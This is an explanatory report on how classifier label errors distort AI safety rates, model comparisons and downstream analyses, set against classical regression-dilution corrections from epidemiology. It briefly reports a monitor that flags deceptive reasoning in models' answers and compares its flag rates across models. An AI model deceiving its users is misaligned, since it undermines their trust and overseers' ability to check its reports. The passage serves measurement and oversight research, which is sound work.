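# Regression dilution in AI safety metrics built on automated labels, and when the correction fails

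## How an automated label becomes a safety rate

Regression dilution occurs when random measurement error makes a statistical relationship look weaker than it is. If researchers study how blood pressure affects the risk of stroke, for example, noisy readings will make them underestimate the effect. Statisticians have known this for more than a century and have standard corrections for it. The simplest divides the estimate by a number that expresses how noisy the readings are.

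A similar problem arises in AI safety. Developers want to know how often a language model produces harmful output, whether a new model does so less often than its predecessor, and what follows when a conversation turns harmful. People cannot read millions of conversations, so developers use a classifier, a program that labels each one as harmful or not. Today the classifier is often another language model. The published safety figure is a count of these labels, some of which are wrong. How much the errors matter, and whether the classical corrections work, depend on how the figure was produced and what it is used for.

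### From sampled outputs to a count

To produce a safety rate, researchers sample outputs, score each one with a classifier, use a threshold to turn each score into a yes or a no, and count the yeses. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes each step. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each message and scored from 0 to 10 how well it fitted the relevant descriptions on a list of 28, such as a user showing delusional thinking. The researchers set the threshold at seven for most descriptions and at nine for the most serious ones. The higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real cases. The resulting yes or no is called a hard label. By these labels, 15.5% of the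 users' messages showed delusional thinking.

That percentage describes people who came forward because something had gone wrong, so it isn't a rate for chatbot users in general. The sampling step matters just as much in developers' own tests. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a language-model grader judged that 72.7% of the August 2025 model's answers on a new mental-health test violated policy. OpenAI had built the test around cases its models were handling badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

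A newer method samples average traffic directly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI estimates a model's misbehaviour rates before releasing it. The team draws user messages uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, keeps each conversation up to that message, and has the unreleased model write the next answer. GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model, then grades the answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, using prompts fixed beforehand. After the release, the team runs the same graders on real traffic and compares the results.

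The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. It reports rates per 100,000 answers because they are so small. In real traffic, the graders flagged GPT-5.4 for harassment 63.4 times per 100,000 answers, for reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs 5.2 times, and for unsafe help with self-harm 3.7 times. The GPT-5.4 sample held roughly 700,000 conversations, so the self-harm rate comes from about 26 flagged answers.

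Figures like these also appear in the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives a pre-release estimate that 99.9534% of the model's answers would not violate the company's harassment policy, which is equivalent to 46.6 violations per 100,000 answers. The sample may well be large enough to keep sampling error within two or three decimal places of the percentage, but that precision doesn't show how often the grader was right.

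### True and assigned labels

To see what wrong labels do, suppose that 100 of 10,000 answers are truly harmful, meaning harmful according to a reference label. A reference label is the verdict that researchers accept as correct, usually because experts reviewed the case. Suppose also that the classifier catches 80 of the 100 harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. In this report, "positive" means harmful or violating, but several OpenAI tables instead report the share of answers that are "not unsafe".

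| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 80 (true positives) | 99 (false positives) | 179 |
| Classifier passes | 20 (false negatives) | 9,801 (true negatives) | 9,821 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

All the basic terms come from these four cells:

- The true rate, θ, is the share of cases that are truly positive: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.
- The flagged rate, p, is the share that the classifier labels positive: 179 of 10,000, or 1.79%.
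- Sensitivity, q, also called recall, is the share of true positives that the classifier flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The false positive rate, f, is the share of true negatives that the classifier flags: 99 of 9,900, or 1%. One minus f is the specificity.
- J, or Youden's index, is sensitivity minus the false positive rate: 0.80 − 0.01 = 0.79. A perfect classifier has a J of 1 and a useless one a J of 0.
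- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive: 80 of 179, or about 45%.

One equation ties the true rate to the flagged rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states it for language-model graders, with specificity where f stands here:

p = qθ + f(1 − θ) = f + Jθ

The middle expression adds the true positives to the false positives, and the last one rearranges the sum into a straight line. If no answers were harmful, the classifier would still report a rate of f, and each percentage point of real harm adds only J percentage points to the flagged rate. In the example, 1% + 0.79 × 1% gives the 1.79% in the table. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls J "a standard summary of test quality", which makes sense because J is the slope of the flagged rate against the true rate.

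The flagged rate exceeds the true rate here because the 99 false positives outnumber the 20 misses. This happens easily when harm is rare, because there are many more harmless cases to mislabel. The problem is hard to see from the percentage of cases where the classifier and the reference labels agree. The classifier in the table agrees with the reference label in 98.8% of cases, while a program that never flagged anything would agree in 99%.

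Sensitivity describes how a classifier performs on harmful cases, and the false positive rate describes how it performs on harmless ones. Precision depends on both, and also on how common harm is. Suppose a condition affects one person in 10,000, and a test catches every sick person but wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000. Among 10,000 people, the test flags the one who is sick and about ten who are healthy, so its precision is about 9%.

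### OpenAI's mental-health figures

That medical comparison, apart from the error rates, comes from a footnote to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which contains some of the most concrete prevalence figures any developer has published. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages and about 0.07% of weekly users show signs of a possible mental health emergency involving psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI explains in the footnote that "to get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives", and warns in the main text that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers substantially.

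If the 0.01% is a plain flagged rate, one message in 10,000, the equation implies that the false positive rate f cannot be much above 0.01%, because false alarms alone would otherwise have produced more flags than OpenAI counted. A classifier with so few false positives is very good by ordinary standards, but if f is 0.005%, about half of the flagged messages are false alarms, and if f is 0.01%, practically all of them are. Misses lower the reported rate, so a classifier with no false positives and a sensitivity of 50% would also report 0.01% when the true rate was 0.02%. OpenAI gives no precision, sensitivity or false positive rate with the estimates, so a reader cannot tell which of these situations holds.

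Counting users instead of messages adds another complication, because someone who sends 50 messages in a week gives the classifier 50 chances to make a mistake. OpenAI does not explain how it gets from messages to users. As a hypothetical example, if a single flagged message were enough to count a user, and the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless message in 100,000, independently each time, then about 0.05% of unaffected users who send 50 messages a week would count as showing signs of psychosis or mania. Even errors this rare could therefore account for most of the reported 0.07%.

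The estimates still give an order of magnitude for flagged cases, but they are weak evidence for the exact number of people affected. Readers are likely to take them as an exact count, although OpenAI calls them an initial analysis that may change materially.

### How OpenAI checked its graders

The deployment study compared forecasts with outcomes, but the same graders labelled both, so the comparison tests whether simulated traffic resembles real traffic and not whether the labels are right. Across 60 pairs of misbehaviour category and model release, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

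Errors shared by the simulated and real measurements can make the forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose the true rate of some misbehaviour is 5 per 100,000 in the simulation and 15 per 100,000 in reality, so the forecast is off by a factor of three. If the grader catches every case of misbehaviour but also flags 20 harmless answers per 100,000 in both settings, the measured rates become 25 and 35, and the forecast appears to be off by a factor of only 1.4.

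Williams and colleagues acknowledge that accurate measurement requires accurate graders, and they describe their rates as outputs of fixed measurement procedures "which have been validated but may be imperfect". For the validation, they refer to graders that OpenAI had checked for earlier system cards, and cite OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

That document reports checks on two relevant classifiers. The first is a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of deception. OpenAI estimated its precision at 81% and its recall at 84% on an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations. Calculating the false positive rate, f, from these figures also requires the share of the dataset that was deceptive. f is about 20% if half the conversations were deceptive, and about 1% if one in twenty was. The higher value cannot hold in real traffic, because the monitor flagged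 only about 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers there. The second classifier looks for factual errors. Human reviewers agreed with it on 75% of claims, but that figure does not separate misses from false alarms.

For disallowed content, which includes harassment, hate and self-harm, the same system card explains what the graders check but gives no error rates. Some of the rarest harms are therefore the least well documented, and these are where a tiny false positive rate matters most. If the graders wrongly flagged one answer in 100,000, those errors would account for about 7 of the 26 self-harm flags for GPT-5.4.

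Automated graders do produce false positives. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports an apparently poor score on hateful content and traces it to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. That score was investigated because it looked bad. When a grader misses harm, the score looks good, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

### Level, outcome and explanatory variable

Researchers use hard labels in three ways, and the same errors have different consequences in each. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) use all three in *Who's in Charge?*, in which an automated system rated 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that the exchange could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions.

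The simplest use of an automated label is to estimate a level, meaning how common a harm is. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. OpenAI's 0.07% and 0.01% are also levels. False positives raise the estimate and misses lower it, and the published rate shows only the net effect.

A label can also serve as the outcome in a study of whether harm differs between models or over time. In a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback, Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons they could not determine. OpenAI used its deception monitor to compare models, and reports flags on about 4.8% of answers from its older model o3 and 2.1% from GPT-5 Thinking. Such comparisons need a classifier that errs in the same way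 for both models or both periods. Even keeping the same classifier takes care. Williams and colleagues used recomputed test scores for GPT-5 because OpenAI had changed its graders since publishing the originals.

Finally, a label can be an explanatory variable, when researchers ask what tends to accompany or follow harmful conversations, such as whether users leave or stay longer. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up to flagged conversations more often than to the average conversation. Moore and colleagues found that conversations continued for substantially longer after messages expressing romantic interest. Label errors in such studies put cases in the wrong group. In the table above, 99 of the 179 flagged answers are harmless, so comparing flagged with unflagged answers largely means comparing harmless answers with each other, and any real difference will look smaller.

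This last case closely resembles the noisy blood-pressure reading, and the classical remedy would be to work out the factor by which the errors shrink the difference, then divide by it. But label error raised the level in the same table from a true 1% to a reported 1.79%, so dividing the level by that factor would move it further from the true value.

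## Regression dilution under the classical assumptions

Statisticians developed the classical correction for continuous measurements, such as blood pressure. Random error in these measurements flattens a regression slope by a predictable factor but doesn't shift the average, so researchers correct only the slope. Each step in deriving the correction depends on an assumption about the errors.

### Noise in the explanatory variable

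Suppose researchers want to know how much an outcome Y changes when some quantity X rises by one unit. The true relationship is a straight line with slope β, plus a residual e that covers everything else affecting Y and is unrelated to X:

Y = α + βX + e

The researchers can't observe X directly. They have a reading W, which is the true value plus noise:

W = X + U

van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, put this in words as Observation = Truth + Error. In the classical version, the noise U averages zero and is unrelated to both X and e. Readings are then no more likely to be too high for people with high true values, or for people with bad outcomes, than for anyone else.

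The usual method of fitting a line, least squares, gives a slope equal to the covariance of W and Y divided by the variance of W. Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average, and covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, derives both parts for astronomical data. The covariance is

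Cov(W, Y) = Cov(X + U, βX + e) = β Var(X)

The noise drops out here because U is unrelated to X and e. It does not drop out of the variance:

Var(W) = Var(X) + Var(U)

In a large sample, the fitted slope is therefore

β × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(U))

Measurement error multiplies the true slope by this fraction, called the attenuation factor λ. The factor equals 1 when there is no error and shrinks towards 0 as the error grows.

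For example, suppose the true slope is 2, the true values have variance 4 and the noise has variance 1. The covariance between the readings and the outcome is 2 × 4 = 8 and the variance of the readings is 4 + 1 = 5, so the fitted slope is 8/5 = 1.6, or 80% of the true slope. If the noise variance were also 4, the fitted slope would be 1, half the true slope.

*Random measurement error and regression dilution bias* (Hutcheon, Chiolero and Hanley, 2010) illustrates the effect with four imaginary patients whose heart-muscle mass rises by exactly one unit for each mm Hg of blood pressure. Errors of 10 mm Hg up or down in the blood-pressure readings cut the fitted slope from 1.00 to 0.71, and errors of 20 cut it to 0.38. The errors spread the points out sideways without changing their heights, which flattens the best-fitting line. The formula gives the same slopes if the true pressures are 120,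 130, 150 and 160, which have a variance of 250. Errors of 10 add a variance of 100, so the slope is 250/(250 + 100), or 0.71.

Collecting a million noisy scores instead of a thousand does not reduce the bias, because λ does not depend on sample size. The estimate only becomes "more precisely wrong", as Hutcheon and colleagues put it, because the margin of error narrows around 1.6 when the true slope is 2.

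The formula describes the average estimate over many repetitions of a study. In a single dataset, chance can push the estimate above the true slope, as van Smeden and colleagues point out. Researchers who have small, noisy samples and report only their statistically significant results are likely to overestimate the effect. A positive finding from noisy measurements therefore does not guarantee that the true effect is larger than the estimate.

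### Noise in the outcome

Now suppose the researchers measure X perfectly and the noise, again with a variance of 1, is in the outcome. They observe Y + V instead of Y, where V averages zero and is unrelated to X and e:

Y + V = α + βX + (e + V)

Noise in the outcome adds to the residual. The outcome's covariance with X is still β Var(X), and the variance of X contains no noise, so the fitted slope is still 2 on average. The mean of the outcome is also right on average because the positive and negative errors cancel.

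The researchers lose precision. With 100 cases and a residual variance of 4, the standard error of the slope, which measures its typical sampling error, rises from 0.100 to 0.112. Another 25 cases would bring it back to 0.100.

Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Measurement Error in Continuous Endpoints in Randomised Trials*, using simulations based on a real trial in which iron supplements raised pregnant women's haemoglobin by 6.9 g/L compared with a placebo. They simulated 50,000 smaller trials with noisier blood tests, which increased the standard deviation of the readings by 75%. The average estimated effect hardly changed, but the share of trials that failed to detect it rose from about 20% to 38%.

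If automated labels met the classical assumptions, a developer could estimate an average level of harm without any correction, and could make up for noise in a comparison of two models by grading more answers. Hard labels violate these assumptions because a harmful case can only be mislabeled as harmless, and a harmless case only as harmful. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit that compares language-model graders with human ratings across hundreds of occupations, similarly warns that independent mean-zero noise in the human ratings doesn't bias their expected average but can still affect figures that depend on a threshold, such as the share of answers rated acceptable.

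### Reliability and disattenuation

The psychologist Charles Spearman described in 1904 how measurement error weakens correlations. A correlation is symmetric in its two variables, so noise in either one weakens it. The observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of each measurement's reliability, which is the share of the variance in the readings that comes from the true values. For a slope, only the explanatory variable's reliability matters, and under the classical assumptions that reliability equals λ.

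Researchers can estimate reliability without knowing any true values by measuring the same people twice. If the two readings are X + U₁ and X + U₂, and the two errors are unrelated, the readings share only X. Their covariance is therefore Var(X), and their correlation is Var(X) / Var(W), the reliability. In the example it is 4/5, or 0.8. Dividing the fitted slope of 1.6 by 0.8 recovers the true slope of 2. Statisticians call this division disattenuation. It also enlarges the standard error, and uncertainty about the reliability enlarges it further.

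Frost and Thompson (2000) explain in *Correcting for regression dilution bias* that repeat readings from just a subset of the participants, or from a separate study, can supply the correction factor.

Work on blood pressure helped make "regression dilution" a common term. *Blood pressure, stroke, and coronary heart disease* (1990) combined nine studies of 420,000 people in total. Earlier analyses had related disease to a single baseline reading, although the quantity of interest was a person's usual pressure over many years. After correction, a long-term diastolic pressure 5 mm Hg lower was associated with at least 34% less stroke. The corrected associations were about 60% stronger than the uncorrected, which implies an attenuation factor of about 1/1.6, or 0.62.

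Spearman's formula also implies a limit on how strongly an accurate grader can correlate with noisy human ratings. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, the researchers repeatedly split the human raters into two halves and compared the halves' average scores for each occupation. The median correlation was only 0.049. A standard adjustment for the smaller size of each half gives a reliability of 0.093 for the full averages. The limit is the square root of that reliability, so even a grader that recovered the true occupation scores perfectly would correlate with the human averages at only about 0.30. The researchers caution that this limit holds only under the classical assumptions, and the reliability estimate is uncertain. Still, when human raters barely agree with one another, a low correlation with their ratings is weak evidence against a grader.

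Averaging several readings reduces regression dilution by reducing the noise that causes it. The average of four independent readings has a quarter of the noise variance of a single reading, which would raise λ in the example from 0.80 to 0.94. Hutcheon and colleagues cite a study of home blood-pressure readings in which the risk of cardiovascular disease rose by 2.0% per mm Hg when researchers used one reading and by 3.5% when they used the average of eight.

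### When the correction overshoots

Disattenuation can also make an estimate worse. Davey Smith and Phillips (1996), in *Inflation in epidemiology*, criticise its use in Intersalt, an international study of salt and blood pressure. People who excreted 100 mmol more sodium in a day had systolic pressure that was 1.6 mm Hg higher. A first correction for regression dilution raised this difference to 3.5 mm Hg, and a later one to 4.3 mm Hg.

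These corrections assume that a person's sodium and blood pressure fluctuate independently around their usual levels. Davey Smith and Phillips cite studies from the Gambia and India in which the two fluctuated together. They add that few researchers who apply such corrections check the assumption.

In the numerical example, the correction overshoots if the noise U and the residual e have a covariance of 1. The covariance of W and Y rises from 8 to 9, and the fitted slope becomes 9/5, or 1.8. Two readings from separate days can still have a correlation of 0.8, so the researchers see no sign of a problem and divide by 0.8 as before, which gives 2.25. The true slope is 2, so the correction replaces an underestimate of 0.2 with an overestimate of 0.25.

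Dividing by the reliability also magnifies associations that aren't causal. Yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both. Davey Smith and Phillips observe that correcting for errors in recording who has yellow fingers would make that association look even stronger.

### Prediction without correction

Researchers who only want to predict an outcome from a noisy reading should keep the uncorrected slope. Suppose the true values and the noise both follow a normal distribution, and a person's reading is 5 units above average. Since differences in true values account for only 80% of the variance in the readings, people with that reading have true values about 4 units above average. The corrected slope of 2 relates outcomes to true values, so their outcomes are about 2 × 4 = 8 units above average. Applying the uncorrected slope of 1.6 to the reading gives the same answer (1.6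 × 5 = 8), while applying the corrected slope gives 10.

The corrected slope is the right one for estimating how the outcome would change if X itself changed. If the relationship is causal and the corrected slope is 2, a treatment that lowers the true value of X by 5 units lowers the outcome by 10.

Ting nevertheless finds that noisy inputs make predictions too low on average for high true values and too high for low ones, because Ting groups cases by true value. People whose true value is 5 units above average have readings that are also 5 above on average. The model predicts outcomes 8 units above average for them, but their actual outcomes are 10 above. Predictions can therefore be wrong on average for people with the same true value even when they are right on average for people with the same reading.

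Even when the goal is only prediction, new measurements must be made in much the same way as the original ones. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) warn in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* that a medical prediction model can perform worse when clinics use a different measurement protocol, or a test from a different manufacturer, from those used to collect the original data.

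### The assumptions

The classical results, and the corrections based on them, rest on five assumptions. Automated labels can violate all of them.

1. The error averages zero. If every reading were 3 units too high, the average would be 3 units too high as well, although the slope would not change.

2. The error is unrelated to the true value. When Nab and colleagues made the simulated blood tests read 5% too high, the error grew with the true haemoglobin level, and the estimated effect of the supplements rose from 6.9 to 7.2 g/L. Some scores have errors that are unrelated to the score and related to the truth, and the formula for λ does not apply to them.

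3. The error is unrelated to the group and to the outcome. In another simulation by Nab and colleagues, only the women who took iron had tests that read 5% too high. The estimated effect nearly doubled, to 13.3 g/L, because the error added 5% of the women's whole haemoglobin level to one side of the comparison. When the supplements had no effect at all, 48% of the trials still found one, compared with the usual 5%. Errors that cancel overall can do the same damage. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) considers language models that stand in for human participants. If a model's answers are too high by δ/2 for one group and too low by δ/2 for another group of equal size, its average error is zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by δ.

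4. The error behaves the same way in the validation sample, where researchers estimate its size, as in the data they want to correct. For reliability, the spread of true values must match too. If the true variance in the new data were 1 instead of 4, with the same noise, λ would be 0.5. A true slope of 2 would appear as 1.0, and dividing by the old reliability of 0.8 would raise it only to 1.25.

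5. The reference is accurate. Researchers who compare readings with a supposedly true value need that value to be right. Repeated readings avoid the need for one, but they reveal only errors that change from one reading to the next. A blood-pressure cuff of the wrong size can give the same wrong answer twice, and the agreement between the two readings then makes the measurement look more reliable than it is.

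## What changes when the measurement is a yes-or-no label

No matter how good the classifier is, a hard label violates the second assumption, that the error is unrelated to the true value. A wrong label is always too low for a harmful answer and too high for a harmless one. In *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels*, Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron (2026) credit this 1973 observation to the econometrician Dennis Aigner and warn that methods developed for classical error do not easily carry over to such labels.

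### How the error depends on the truth

Let Z be the true value, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and let L be the hard label. The error is L − Z. Among harmless answers, the error is 1 for the share f that the classifier wrongly flags and 0 for the rest, so it averages f. Among harmful answers, it is −1 for the share that the classifier misses, 1 − q, so it averages −(1 − q). Because J = q − f, one formula covers both cases:

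average error given Z = f − (1 − J)Z

The average error is lower when Z = 1 than when Z = 0, so the error is negatively correlated with the truth unless the classifier is perfect. *The neglected problem of measurement error in categorical data* (1985) adds that errors in a binary variable are unlikely to average zero, which breaks the first classical assumption too. Across all cases the average error is f − (1 − J)θ, which is zero only if misses and false positives are equal in number.

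A single example shows the consequences for levels, outcomes and explanatory variables. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates each day what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules, with a language model as the classifier. To show what label errors do to rare harms, they consider a true rate of 0.1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Applied to a million chatbot answers, these rates give the following counts:

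| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 900 | 999 | 1,899 |
| Classifier passes | 100 | 998,001 | 998,101 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier looks excellent by both its error rate and its J. It mislabels 1,099 answers in a million, or 0.11%, and its J is 0.90 − 0.001 = 0.899.

### Levels move towards a crossing point

The flagged rate is p = f + Jθ = 0.1% + 0.899 × 0.1%, or about 0.19%, which is 90% above the true rate of 0.1%. With a million answers, the usual 95% confidence interval would be narrow, from about 0.181% to 0.198%, but would exclude the true rate.

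The same classifier can also understate harm. The average error, f − (1 − J)θ, is zero when the true rate equals f / (1 − J), which is 0.001 / 0.101, or about 1%, in the example. The flagged rate is too high below this point and too low above it. On a test set of difficult prompts where 70% of the answers were truly harmful, the classifier would flag only 63% of all answers.

Writing θ* for the crossing point, a little algebra turns the equation for the flagged rate into

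p − θ* = J(θ − θ*)

Label errors therefore shrink the distance between a rate and the crossing point θ* by the factor J. This raises the measured rate of a rare harm, whereas classical error pulls a slope towards zero. Researchers who know q and f can invert the equation to recover the true rate.

Since 1 − J is the miss rate plus the false positive rate, the crossing point depends on the balance between the two kinds of error. A worse classifier can therefore produce a flagged rate closer to the true rate. If sensitivity in the example dropped from 90% to 50%, the flagged rate would fall to 0.15%, closer to the true 0.1%, because the 500 misses would offset more of the 999 false positives. A close match between a flagged rate and a known true rate is poor evidence that the individual labels are right.

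Missing harmful cases can lower a measured rate by at most the share missed, but false positives add f/θ to the relative error, which grows without limit as harm becomes rarer. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest therefore writes its classifier's instructions to minimise false positives while keeping sensitivity above a set level. It also treats unexpected rises in a measured rate as suspect until staff have checked them.

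### Differences between groups shrink by J

When researchers compare two models, the label is the outcome. If the true rates are θ₁ and θ₂ and the classifier has the same error rates for both models, the flagged rates are f + Jθ₁ and f + Jθ₂. Subtracting one from the other removes f:

p₁ − p₂ = J(θ₁ − θ₂)

The same holds for a slope. If the true rate rises by two percentage points a month, the flagged rate rises by 2J points a month. The false positives cancel only if the false positive rate is the same on both sides of the comparison. Unequal error rates can create a difference where none exists.

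Label error biases the difference between two models' rates, whereas classical noise in an outcome would not. Harmful answers can only be mislabeled as harmless, and the model with more harm has more of them. Its average error is therefore lower than the other model's by (1 − J) times the true difference, so the difference in flagged rates is J times the true difference. In the rare-harm example, suppose a new model halves the true rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. The flagged rate falls by 0.045 percentage points, which is 90% of the true absolute difference.

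In 1954 the biostatistician Irwin Bross asked how misclassification affects significance tests that compare two groups. One of his examples was a large survey that classifies people as mental-health cases if their questionnaire score exceeds a critical point, much as a safety grader turns scores into verdicts. *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (Gullen, Bearman and Johnson, 1968) gives the formula above in terms of disease rates and credits it to a 1956 paper by Rubin, Rosenbaum and Cobb.

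Gullen and colleagues found the result partly reassuring because, under equal error rates, the apparent difference is never larger than the true one, and it points in the right direction as long as each kind of error affects fewer than half of the relevant cases. But label errors reduce statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference. In the rare-harm example, the difference to be detected is slightly smaller and false positives make the flagged rates noisier, so a study would need about 2.8 times as many answers as with perfect labels to detect the halving equally reliably.

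Shrinkage makes a real effect look smaller and harder to detect. That is conservative when a researcher claims that a treatment works, but it makes a developer's claim that an update did not increase harm easier to support.

Economists reached the same factor from a different starting point. Many of their outcomes are binary, such as whether someone has a job, and they often model the probability of a yes with a probit or logit curve, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the explanatory variables change. Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*, studied what happens when some of the recorded answers are wrong. If F is the true probability, the probability of a recorded yes is

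f + J × F

Label errors compress the curve so that it runs from f to q instead of from 0 to 1. A standard probit or logit model assumes the full range, so its coefficients are biased, even in large samples. *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis* (Hausman, 2001) explains that researchers can instead estimate f, q and the coefficients together. They need no reference labels, provided that the two error rates add up to less than 1 (that is, J is positive).

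The method relies on the assumed shape of the curve for information about the errors, which is a weakness for rare harms. If no group of conversations has a true rate above 1%, the data cover only the bottom of the curve and provide almost no information about its ceiling, which is the sensitivity. Meyer and Mittag (2017) extended the analysis to errors related to the explanatory variables. They compared their bias formulas with simulations and validation data and found them accurate in samples of realistic size. They also reported that the formulas imply attenuation in most situations.

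### Percentage changes suffer most when harm is rare

Rare-harm figures are most misleading when safety reports express progress as a percentage reduction, as they often do. When the true rate halves from 0.1% to 0.05%, the flagged rate falls by only 24%, from 0.190% to 0.145%.

The false positives explain the gap. They contribute about 0.1 percentage points before the improvement and about 0.1 afterwards, so more than half of the starting rate cannot respond to the improvement at all. In general,

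apparent percentage change = true percentage change × Jθ / p

where θ and p are the starting rates. In the example Jθ / p is 0.0899 / 0.1899, or 0.47. Even if the new model eliminated the harm completely, the flagged rate would fall by only 47%, and if the harm doubled, the flagged rate would rise by only 47%.

The same classifier would measure the improvement almost perfectly on a difficult test set. If the true rate there fell from 70% to 35%, the flagged rate would fall from 63.0% to 31.6%, a reduction of 49.9%. A developer that halved harm in both settings could therefore report a 50% reduction on its test set and a 24% reduction in live traffic, and might wrongly conclude that the improvement did not carry over to real users.

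OpenAI's monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's answers as deceptive and 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's, a fall of 56%. OpenAI does not report the monitor's false positive rate. If it was 1% for both models, subtracting it would leave 3.8% and 1.1%, a fall of 71%, and the published comparison would understate the improvement.

Sensitivity does not affect this last calculation, because it scales both remaining rates equally. A classifier that missed half of all harm but never raised a false alarm would halve the reported level and every absolute difference, but the percentage changes would be correct.

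### Labels as explanatory variables

Researchers who ask what happens after harmful conversations use the label to sort conversations into two groups. Suppose 60% of users return the next day after a harmful conversation and 40% after a harmless one, a true difference of 20 percentage points. The flagged group in the example contains 900 harmful conversations and 999 harmless ones. If the wrongly flagged conversations have the same return rate as other harmless ones, the return rate in the flagged group is about 49.5%. The unflagged group is almost entirely harmless, so its return rate is about 40.0%. The measured difference is 9.5 points, less than half the true one.

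The general formula follows from the make-up of the two groups. Let b be the true difference in the average outcome between harmful and harmless cases. The flagged group contains harmful cases in proportion to the precision, so its average is higher than the harmless average by b × precision. The unflagged group contains some harmful cases too. Their share is one minus the negative predictive value, which is the share of unflagged cases that are truly harmless. Subtracting gives

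measured difference = b × (precision + negative predictive value − 1)

The factor in brackets is κ. In the example, the precision is 47.4% and the negative predictive value is 99.99%, so κ is 0.47. *Regression with a binary independent variable subject to errors of observation* (Aigner, 1973) established this kind of downward bias for least squares regression.

The least squares formula gives κ in another form, which makes it easier to compare with the classical factor λ. The covariance of the label with the truth is Jθ(1 − θ), and the variance of the label is p(1 − p), so

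κ = Jθ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)]

The classical λ is the variance of the truth divided by the variance of the reading. The formula for κ has the same ratio, multiplied by J, because a label's errors partly cancel the variation in the truth. Both factors depend on how much the true values vary, and for a binary variable that depends on how common the positives are. J stays the same as long as the classifier's error rates do, but κ changes with the true rate. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the figures are:

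| True rate | Flagged rate | J | κ | How a true halving appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 63% | 0.899 | 0.81 | 50% fall |
| 10% | 9.1% | 0.899 | 0.98 | 49% fall |
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.899 | 0.90 | 45% fall |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 0.899 | 0.47 | 24% fall |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.899 | 0.08 | 4% fall |

At a true rate of 0.01%, more than 90% of flagged cases are false positives, and the labels preserve almost none of the true relationship. At a true rate of 70%, κ is lower than at 10% because a substantial share of the unflagged cases are missed positives.

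Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to attenuation. A classifier that is right 72% of the time, with equal error rates and equal numbers of positives and negatives, has a κ of 0.44, about the same as the classifier in the rare-harm example, which is right 99.89% of the time.

J can be just as misleading for choosing a classifier. Pinterest compared several language models with a single human reviewer on expert-labelled content. For one policy, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a J 0.7 percentage points above the reviewer's, while Claude Opus 4.6 had a J 11.3 points below it because it missed much more violating content. Yet Opus had higher precision, 1.7 points above the reviewer's, while Gemini's was 4.3 points below. On the same test set, higher precision means a higher ratio of sensitivity to false positive rate. That ratio and the true rate determine how much of a percentage change the labels preserve,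 and for rare harms they also nearly determine κ. If the error rates were the same on live traffic, Gemini would preserve more of an absolute difference between two groups, and Opus would be better for tracking percentage changes or studying what follows a rare harm.

Researchers sometimes label both variables automatically, for example to test whether flattering answers are more likely to precede delusional messages. Gullen and colleagues worked out this case assuming that the two labels' errors are independent. The measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by J for the outcome label and κ for the explanatory label. If half the cases are positive on the explanatory variable and all four error rates are 10%, each factor is 0.8 and only 64% of the difference remains. Independence is a strong assumption when one language model assigns both labels after reading the same conversation.

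The formula for κ also assumes that a false positive has the same effect on the outcome as any other harmless case. Dobi and colleagues report that content wrongly flagged at Pinterest is rarely innocuous and usually borderline. If the same were true of the chatbot conversations, and 50% of users returned after a borderline conversation, the measured difference would be nearly 15 points instead of 9.5. Dividing it by 0.47 would give about 31 points, well above the true 20.

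### Why repeating the label gives the wrong correction

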